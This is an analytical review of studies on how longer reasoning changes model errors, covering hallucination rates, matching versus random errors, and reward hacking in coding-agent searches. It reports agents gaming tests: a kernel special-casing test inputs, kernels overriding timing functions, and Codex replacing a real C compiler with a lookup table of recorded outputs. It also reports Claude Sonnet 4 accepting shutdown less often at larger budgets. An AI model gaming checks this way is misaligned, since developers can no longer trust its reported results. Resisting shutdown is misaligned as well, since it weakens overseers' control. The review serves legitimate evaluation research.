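Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes results at several levels of effort. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't fully correct, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong across all questions. Multiplying it by the share of questions without a fully correct answer gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. The table does this for results published in 2026.

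| Model | Setting | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | medium to extra high | 38% to 44% | 38% to 45% | 61% to 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium to high | 22% to 24% | 33% to 41% | 42% to 54% |
| gpt-oss-120B | low to high | 16% to 22% | 66% to 72% | 78% to 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low to high | 47% to 56% | 45% to 40% | 85% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no reasoning to maximum | 45% to 46% | 42% to 33% | 76% to 61% |

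At higher effort, the three OpenAI models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers, but they also made up a larger share of its failures because the number of questions it declined fell proportionally more. Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers fell both per question and as a share of failures. Its comparison starts from no reasoning, though, and GPT-5 mini's wrong answers also fell sharply over that first step, from 72% at minimal effort to 33% at medium.

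Results for gpt-oss-120B differ between benchmarks. On the Arabic questions from Aijaz and colleagues, higher effort reduced its wrong answers from 80.8% to 73.6%, though this result is uncertain because almost half of all high-effort samples hit the token limit while the model was still thinking. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B had declined only 1.3% of these questions, so it had almost no refusals to turn into guesses. On AA-Omniscience, refusals and partial answers fell from about 18% of its responses at low effort to 7% at high effort.

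More reasoning effort doesn't always make models less willing to abstain. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on requests to fix bugs that didn't exist, where the right response was to leave the code alone. The model left it alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

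Training can affect the kind of error a model makes more than the thinking budget does. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that at maximum effort, wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only 51% of its successor GPT-6 Astra's. Astra was also 4 points more accurate, so it became more cautious without losing correct answers overall. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision of the benchmark, wrong answers made up only 4% of the failures of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, so a model can evidently think at length and still decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

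## Whether longer reasoning makes errors more alike or more random

On factual questions, taking a majority vote over a model's sampled answers reduced errors, partly because its wrong guesses were scattered over many dates and names. This method, called self-consistency, works best when the wrong answers differ from each other. If a model makes the same mistake in most samples, the vote selects that mistake, and the agreement makes it look reliable.

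Some studies find that longer reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, while others find that it makes them more random. These findings seem to conflict largely because the researchers varied and measured different things.

### Whether two wrong answers match

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the errors of Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training can't explain a difference in errors. The comparison covers two sizes, 8B and 32B, and five benchmarks. Three have open-ended math problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC), and two are multiple choice (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). The full study, which includes four other models, has 74,944 samples, eight per problem.

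The study's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them give the particular answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose that four of six wrong answers are A and two are B. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to pick one answer and then another. Of these, 4 × 3 = 12 give A twice and 2 × 1 = 2 give B twice, so the index is 14/30, or about 0.47. It would be 0 if all six answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

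In all ten comparisons, the average index was higher with thinking on. The increases ranged from 0.035 to 0.431, with a median of 0.133. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the 8B model's index rose from 0.650 to 0.771.

Thinking also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors were on fewer and harder problems. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. No single comparison is strong evidence. The one for the 8B model on MATH-500 uses 21 problems, and the ten comparisons reuse the same problems and model family. But it would be surprising if they all moved in the same direction by chance.

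The 8B model also gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

The models probably wrote out some reasoning even with thinking off. Across the two sizes, their responses averaged 1,405 tokens with thinking off and 6,324 with it on.

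### What matching errors do to a vote

Suppose three of eight samples are correct. The correct answer wins by three votes to one if the five wrong answers all differ, but loses by four votes to three if four of them match.

Matching errors also make agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is right. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, Althoubi measured how often a correct answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one. For the 8B model, this happened 86.9% of the time with thinking off and 80.5% with it on, and the 32B model showed a similar drop. Agreement is therefore still a good indicator of whether an answer is right, despite the paper's title. When Althoubi analysed the five benchmarks separately, however, the drop appeared on only three.

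Thinking did little overall harm to voting because it left fewer problems at risk. Althoubi counted a problem as at risk if fewer than half of its samples were correct, meaning at most three of eight. On average, 36.9% of problems were at risk with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples closed 31% of the 8B model's gap to perfect accuracy with thinking on and 32% with it off.

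Among the at-risk problems, voting seemed to work less well with thinking on. When only a minority of the 8B model's answers were correct, the vote still picked the correct answer for 6.7% of problems with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. There were too few such problems to rule out chance.

Althoubi's data can also show whether matching errors became more common overall. Multiplying the average collision index by the number of problems with at least two wrong answers gives the expected number of problems on which two wrong answers picked at random would match. The table shows this calculation for the 8B model, with thinking off and then on.

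| Benchmark | Problems with at least two wrong answers | Collision index | Problems where two wrong answers would match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 117 to 25 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 44 to 13 |
| AIME | 79 to 28 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 11 to 7 |
| AMC | 39 to 13 | 0.22 to 0.25 | 9 to 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 135 to 100 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 88 to 77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 to 65 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 60 to 49 |

On every benchmark, wrong answers were more likely to match when the budget was larger, but fewer problems had matching errors. This supports the claim that a larger budget makes a larger share of errors look reliable, but counts against the stronger claim that such errors become more frequent.

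Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote gave a different result only 1.5% of the time.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) appended "Wait" to prolong the thinking of three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K was 82.2% when the model stopped on its own, after an average of 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000.

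Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to growing randomness. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line, and the reward for an answer is a bell curve centred on the best one. Let d be the distance from the model's average answer to the best answer, and let s be the variance of the model's answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The expected reward is proportional to

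s^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/(2s)),

which is highest when s = d². If the model's answers are tightly clustered around the wrong place, spreading them out helps until s reaches d² and does harm after that.

That explanation for the early gain is doubtful. Math benchmarks give no credit for close answers, and randomly changing a wrong number rarely produces the right one. The gain of five percentage points more likely came from the model correcting some of its mistakes.

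The evidence for growing randomness is that the smallest model's answers became more spread out. On MATH-500, their entropy, which measures this spread and is zero if all the answers are the same, rose from 0.02 at the natural length to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%.

The entropy measure probably picks up differences in wording as well as in final answers. If it reflected only final answers, then with 78.3% of them correct, an entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong ones to be spread over more than a thousand values per problem if the unit is bits, and far more if it is nats.

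Ghosal and colleagues also sampled answers after a single, fixed stretch of reasoning, so low entropy means that the reasoning has settled the answer. Separate attempts could still each settle firmly on a different answer. Althoubi nonetheless treats the low entropy at natural length as a sign that both studies found concentrated answers.

Ghosal and colleagues also divided the token budget among independent attempts and took a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 points over natural thinking, while using the same budget to force the model to continue reasoning lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The harm therefore came from prolonging a finished line of reasoning rather than from the amount of computation.

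### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

For a multiple-choice question, suppose a share p of the model's answers are correct, and shares q₁, q₂ and so on go to the wrong options. Using squared error, one of the versions in the paper,

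error = 2(1 − p)

bias² = (1 − p)² + Σq²

variance = 1 − p² − Σq².

Incoherence may sound like the opposite of the collision index, but both can rise at once.

| Eight answers to one question | Collision index | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 correct, 4 A, 2 B | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 4 correct, 4 A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 A | 1.00 | 0.00 |

From the top row to the middle row, the wrong answers become identical, but incoherence rises because the model now alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one. Since the collision index is calculated only from wrong answers and incoherence also depends on correct ones, the same set of answers can show both more matching errors and higher incoherence.

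The difference is even greater for code, where Hägele and colleagues recorded whether each unit test passed. If a test passes in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A test that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 90%, whether the failing programs all share one bug or each have a different one.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software issues and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that this association doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. Hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and less consistent answers.

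Another analysis by Hägele and colleagues partly addresses this objection by comparing, for each question, the runs longer than the median with the shorter ones. The errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. The question's difficulty can't explain this, but length may still be a symptom rather than a cause. For example, a run that reaches conflicting results may go on longer because the model has to choose between them.

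Changing the budget setting is a better test of cause and effect. On GPQA, larger thinking budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper's main finding, that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent failures, therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens when a user asks a model to think for longer.

Averaging several samples reduces incoherence much more. Averaging E samples divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed for o4-mini with up to 32 samples. If a single sample has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3, its incoherence is 60%. Averaging 32 samples lowers that to about 4%. Averaging doesn't change the model's behaviour, but almost all of the remaining error comes from mistakes the model makes consistently.

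Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an earlier post, points out that incoherence can be very high when both bias and variance are tiny, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that simple, measurable definitions predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. That may be true, but readers still need the error rate to interpret incoherence.

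### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer. They tested nine models by requesting larger thinking budgets. They also let the models decide how long to think, sampled five responses per question, and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones.

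One set of tasks added distractions to simple counting questions. A prompt might state that the user has an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended thinking, but with larger budgets its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. DeepSeek-R1, given five mathematical distractions, was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. For OpenAI's o3, by contrast, larger budgets hardly affected accuracy with mathematical distractions and improved it with code.

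Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question described the birthday paradox, in which people in a room are surprisingly likely to share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on such questions, probably because the distractions made the paradox harder to recognize.

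In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, and its correlation with the real grades was 0.73. As Opus 4's budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with more thinking.

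The remaining accuracy task used logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which property. All nine models were less accurate in their longer responses to the same puzzle. The shortest responses tended to work through the clues systematically, while the longest tried many possibilities and expressed doubt about earlier deductions. Changing the reasoning budget had mixed results. As with incoherence, accuracy varied more with natural differences in length than with the budget, which would make sense if losing track of a puzzle leads to both errors and longer responses.

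Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget grew, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so the failures don't show that it usually does. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They also didn't measure whether the wrong answers matched, which probably varies between the failures. Relying too much on sleep and stress would shift many predictions in a consistent way, which adds bias, while unfocused reasoning on a logic puzzle can lead to almost any answer, which adds variance.

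Newer models can also do worse at the highest effort settings. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) varied the effort of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten difficult legal tasks. More effort helped on average, but on a few tasks accuracy at the highest setting was less than half that at medium effort. Geng and Liu write that the extra reasoning entrenched a wrong approach. However, the best setting varied from task to task, and the two models' accuracy often moved in opposite directions, so some of these drops may be chance. Repeating the runs at the highest setting would help distinguish entrenchment from chance, because an entrenched approach should recur.

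### How the findings fit together

| Study | What varied | What it measured | Result with longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Althoubi | Thinking mode off or on | Whether two wrong answers match | More alike |
| Hägele and colleagues | Thinking budget | Share of error from variance | Slightly less random, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Hägele and colleagues | Natural length on the same question | Share of error from variance | More random |
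| Ghosal and colleagues | Thinking forced past its natural end | Spread of answers after fixed reasoning | More random |
| Gema and colleagues | Thinking budget and natural length | Mainly accuracy | Depends on the task and model |

The top two rows matter most for someone deciding how much thinking to allow, because the researchers changed a setting and the model still chose when to stop. In both, a larger budget seems to make the remaining errors somewhat more consistent. Natural length is more useful as a warning. If one response to a question is much longer than the others, the model may be struggling, and its answer is less likely to be repeatable.

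The evidence for this reconciliation is incomplete. Althoubi compared only two settings, and Hägele and colleagues' measure mixes correct answers with wrong ones. Computing one model's collision index on the same problems at several thinking budgets would test the reconciliation directly.

### Which of these errors are fabricated or motivated

Two matching wrong answers may both come from an ordinary misconception, just as several AI judges can make the same mistake about a proof. The collision index doesn't show whether a model invented a step or reasoned toward a conclusion it had already chosen. High variance doesn't rule out fabrication, since a model could invent a different fact in every sample.

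Most of the failures that Gema and colleagues describe involve no fabrication or motivated reasoning. A distracted model uses irrelevant information from the prompt. A model that mistakes a trivial question for the birthday paradox chooses the wrong method, and one that gives too much weight to sleep makes a poor assumption. These errors differ from the invented sources that models cited on factual questions. Such errors would become fabrications if the model claimed, for example, to have checked data showing that sleep matters most.

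Claude Sonnet 4's statements about being shut down are harder to classify. With a large reasoning budget, it wrote of "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact with people, but it often questioned whether such a preference was real or simulated. Researchers have no agreed way to check a model's report of a feeling, so this evidence isn't enough to class these answers as fabricated.

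One of Althoubi's results might seem to point to motivated reasoning. Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether an answer was correct, including the probability that the model assigned to the words of its final answer. For the 8B model, a higher probability raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct when thinking was off, but lowered it when thinking was on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning had already committed the model to an answer, so high confidence reflected only the strength of that commitment.

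Even if that is right, a model can commit to an answer because its earlier steps led there, which is how reasoning is supposed to work. The sign may also have changed because the signals overlap, which can give one of them a negative weight even if, taken alone, it is higher for correct answers. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes, so thinking didn't reverse it.

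## Long searches for faster kernels and larger programs

A coding agent can spend a large inference-time budget improving one program over many rounds. In each round, the model edits the code, and the software runs it on public tests and returns the score to guide the next edit. At the end, the system usually submits the version with the highest public score. Unlike a model that resamples code from scratch, this model can use earlier scores when it edits, so a weakness in the tests can affect both the code it writes and the version the system keeps.

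The proxy-real gap, the public score minus the score on hidden tests, measures the effect.

Much of the evidence on long searches comes from three studies by Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE, the search agent all three use. Results from other groups support some of Weco's findings and complicate others.

### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as normalizing a layer's outputs, on a graphics processor. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Weco's researchers had three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) search for faster versions of 43 kernels, with 100 steps per search. The public score compared the kernel's speed when run alone with that of the original code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The hidden score measured how fast a full model trained with the kernel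 in it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster alone but training with it failed or was no faster.

The study later became an appendix to *SpecBench*, a larger paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). The study is best known for a figure that rises from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, but it describes this figure in two ways and also reports higher hacking rates.

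| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 26.4% rising to 57.8% | In the abstract, the percentage of reward hacking. In the results, the gap between the rates of public and real success |
| 78.5% | The hacking rate in ordinary searches, averaged over the three models |
| 73.8% | The hacking rate in all searches, including those in which the model also reviewed its own work |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 57.8% is the hacking rate after 100 steps, it should be close to 78.5% or 73.8%, since those searches also ran for 100 steps. If it is the difference between two success rates, it equals the hacking rate minus the share of kernels that sped up training without being faster alone. With a hacking rate of 78.5%, that share would have to be 20.7%, which is implausible because it would include nearly every kernel that wasn't a hack. The study defines the hacking rate as a share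 of all tasks. The numbers would fit if 78.5% were instead a share of the kernels that were faster alone, and if those made up about 74% of all kernels.

Under either description, the rise doesn't show that later speedups are less genuine than earlier ones. Suppose that at every budget, three-quarters of the kernels that run faster on their own fail to speed up training. If the share of kernels that run faster on their own grows from 35% to 77%, the hacking rate grows from 26% to 58%, as in the study, and real successes grow from 9% to 19%. The remaining kernels are open failures because they show no speedup at all, so false speedups grow from 29% to 72% of all failures. This would support the claim that false positives become more frequent with a larger budget, even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

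The threshold for a real success also matters. If an operation takes 2% of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast cuts training time by only 1%. Timing noise could easily hide a gain that small, and the study would then count a sound kernel as a hack.

### Exploits, slow baselines and ordinary optimizations

Even without a long search, kernels can score much better on a proxy measure than on the real goal. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drew five samples per problem from each of seven models, without feedback. By the usual measure, GPT-5.5's correct kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under stricter checks, the average fell to 0.88 times, which is slower than PyTorch.

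One cause was an exploit of the standard test inputs, which are never negative. An operation called ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so for one problem GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input without computing anything. It passed with a reported speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing them on negative, very large and very small inputs.

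But much of the drop came from using a faster baseline, not from catching cheating. The usual comparison runs PyTorch without a common setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster but slightly less precise. On problems that combine several operations, turning that setting on lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it to 0.85. A kernel that beats a slow baseline but loses to a realistic one has a proxy-real gap caused by the choice of baseline.

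Researchers also disagree about which tricks are exploits. Weco's kernel study counts specializing to a narrow set of input shapes as an exploit, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as legitimate. Lower precision is also disputed. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, automatic checks rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions as exploits, most often for calculating in lower precision than the task required. Other rejected submissions are harder to defend, such as the 134 kernels that overrode the timing functions to report false speeds.

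### Asking the agent to review its search

Weco's researchers tried to reduce hacking by having the model review its own search. For each review, they gave the model the versions it had tried, the changes between them and their scores, and asked it to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged a problem, later prompts included the warning. They tested this on the kernels and on ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, which ask for good approximate solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. On the contest problems, hacking meant improving on a few public test cases but not on the full hidden set.

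| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, contest problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, reviewing after 15% of steps seemed to help a lot, while reviewing slightly more or less often didn't help at all. That difference has no obvious cause, so chance may explain part of the benefit. Reviewing after each new best score gave the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on contest problems.

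In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from reflection. They gave seven agents data-prediction tasks in which an optional shortcut raises the public score but doesn't work on new data. In one task, several rows come from the same device, so an agent can look up a device's past values instead of predicting them. This fails on the hidden data, which has only new devices. The agents edited and rescored their solutions until their time ran out. Two AI judges found that 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. In a further test, the agents hacked in 40 of 71 runs when asked to assess the validity of each experiment, and in 35 of 63 runs when not asked.

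Reflection may do little because the agents often already know about the problem. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at some point in most of their hacked runs. But they may not have known that the shortcut was unwanted. Without the warning, the instructions were only to get a high public score, and looking up a device's past values is sensible if the same devices will appear again. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described its shortcut as a successful strategy.

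### From kernels to whole programs

*SpecBench*, which Weco released in May 2026, extends the measurement from single kernels to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel, and the reference solutions run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test requires all three in one query. The specification requires the program to handle such combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests.

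Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge benchmark had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. This resembles the earlier finding that programs that pass their tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models.

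Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Length is only a rough guide to the gap, since the fitted trend accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

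This trend is across tasks of different sizes, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent searches for longer on the same task. Part of the trend may come from the long tasks having fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test per 96 lines, while the long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when the agent can combine the features but has had no signal to do so, and can backfire when combining them is hard.

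### What happens as the search continues

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each search step, which tests the budget's effect more directly. They compared three search methods. Linear search revises the latest version each time and submits the last one. Autoresearch also works along a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions. At each step it can start a new draft, fix a bug or improve a promising version, and it favours versions with high visible scores.

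The results are mixed. To describe typical runs, Zhao and colleagues averaged the middle half of the gaps. For Codex and Claude Code, this average started fairly low and rose in the later steps. For OpenCode, it was high for most of the search. Among the search methods, the average rose with AIDE and linear search but stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch. The clearest evidence that the problem worsens comes from the worst tenth of runs, where large gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew.

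No search method consistently produced the smallest gap. Claude Code ended with gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three. Codex had its best hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Linear search did not give Claude Code clearly smaller gaps, as it should have if keeping the version with the best visible score were the main cause of the gaps.

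The gap between visible and hidden test scores can also grow while the program improves. Suppose an early version passes 40% of visible tests and 35% of hidden ones, and a later version passes 95% and 60%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 35, although the later version is better on both. A program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, so the gap will tend to grow as a search turns broken programs into partly working ones, even if the agent never games a test. Plotting the hidden score itself over the search would show whether longer searches make the program worse.

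In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), who worked outside Weco, studied four search systems that ran for 100 steps each. On contest problems from ALE-Bench, they took each program that set a new best public score and scored it again on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 points on the private tests. The study confirms that long searches can overfit, but it covers only 30 combinations of system and problem, too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

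Earlier agents that build machine-learning models had stopped improving or got worse during long searches, and researchers had blamed overfitting. *AIRA2*, a paper from Meta (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of this to noisy scores. If each version is tested on a different random split of the data, a mediocre one can win because it got an easy split, and a bug in the scoring code can inflate a result. The paper's system uses the same split for every version, hides the correct answers from the agent and does the scoring itself. It also chooses the final version using data kept out of the search. With these changes, the average percentile rank on 30 data-science competitions rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72 hours.

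Those changes removed noise, but they also removed opportunities for gaming, because agents could no longer report their own scores. Still, the result shows that a long search can be harmless when the score is reliable.

### The compiler that looked up its answers

The most striking case in *SpecBench* is a search in which Codex used AIDE to build a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. At one point in the search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, so it was incomplete, but much of what it could do carried over to new programs.

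In a later version, Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matched a fingerprint of each test program to its output. The supposed compiler calculated a program's fingerprint, looked up the output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

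AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Replacing the real compiler with the table raised the visible score by 44 points and lowered the hidden score by 43, so the gap between the two scores grew from 10 points to 97. The change also made the failure much harder to notice. A developer who received the real compiler would see nearly half of the visible tests fail and know it needed more work. The lookup table passes almost all of them, though running a single new program would reveal the problem.

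Both behaviour and selection contributed to this failure. Codex introduced an exploit during the search, and AIDE then selected it over a working alternative. If AIDE had chosen between the two versions using separate tests, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system does, it would have kept the real compiler.

The lookup table is an exploit because it gets the score without compiling anything. Recording GCC's outputs and building a table from them takes several purposeful steps, so this was more than unwitting overfitting. But neither the table nor its score shows whether the model recognized that a user would object.

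### Honest failures that count as reward hacking

In their case studies of the generated programs, Zhao and colleagues rarely found deliberate exploits. Far more often, features worked alone but failed in combination, or the program mishandled unusual cases. These findings contradict their claim that a positive proxy-real gap, which they call the "reward hacking gap", reflects gaming of the visible tests.

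One agent built a database with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and it passed every visible test. But the grouping code couldn't access columns from a joined table, so queries that combined joins and grouping failed. The database passed only 35% of hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. Human programmers make the same mistake when they build parts separately and never test them together.

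The gap treats very different programs alike:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real compiler from the middle of the search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with features that don't combine | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Program that doesn't work | 0% | 0% | 0 |

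The fourth program is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside *SpecBench*. Its developers tested it on a large suite that contains only valid C programs. It handles valid programs well, and almost all of its gap comes from invalid programs that it should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, arguing that the compiler was optimized for that suite.

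This compiler never used *SpecBench*'s visible tests during development, so its gap can't come from overfitting to them. The hidden tests are harder for it. A gap can therefore have at least two sources, a difference in difficulty between the two sets of tests and changes that help only with the visible tests. To separate them, researchers could have agents build the same programs from the specification without any visible tests, then score the results on both sets. That gap would estimate the difference in difficulty, and any additional gap in the ordinary runs would be evidence of overfitting.

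A stronger sign of gaming is a hidden score that falls while the visible score rises, as happened in the compiler search. Even that isn't conclusive, because a legitimate edit can fix one feature and break another.

The distinction may matter less to a user, however. A database that loses columns is as useless for a complex query as one that memorized the tests, and both pass the visible tests. The gap is a reasonable measure of false positives, but its growth over a search isn't evidence that agents become more deceptive as they work. The two problems also need different remedies. Tests that combine features might help an agent with poor integration, but an agent that memorizes outputs could memorize the new ones too.

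### A redesigned search agent that hacked less

Weco's third study, from September 2026, found that the design of the search can change the hacking rate even when the model stays the same. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another agent's code. That code decides which version of a program to work on next, what the model reads and which version to submit. Starting from a simplified AIDE, the system tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. It judged each rewritten agent by how well its programs did on hidden data, while the agent being rewritten saw only the public scores.

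Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on kernels, which had not been used to choose the rewrites. The original agent hacked in 55% of cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%. All four agents used Gemini 3 Flash and had a limit of 20 steps.

The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a type of model to train, so the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The final agent beat the human-built one by about three cases, too few to show that it is better. The fall from 21 to 12 is larger, though several cases can involve the same kernel and so aren't fully independent.

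These rates aren't comparable with those from the earlier kernel study, because the definition of a hack changed. A kernel now counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast when run alone and either kept less than half of that speedup inside training or crashed there. The hack rate can also fall because an agent speeds up fewer kernels, since only kernels that are faster when run alone can count as hacks.

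Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. The original agent always built on the highest-scoring version. The final agent alternates between five approaches, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different approach on its best version so far. It also gives the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. Any of these changes might stop the agent from spending most of its search refining an early exploit.

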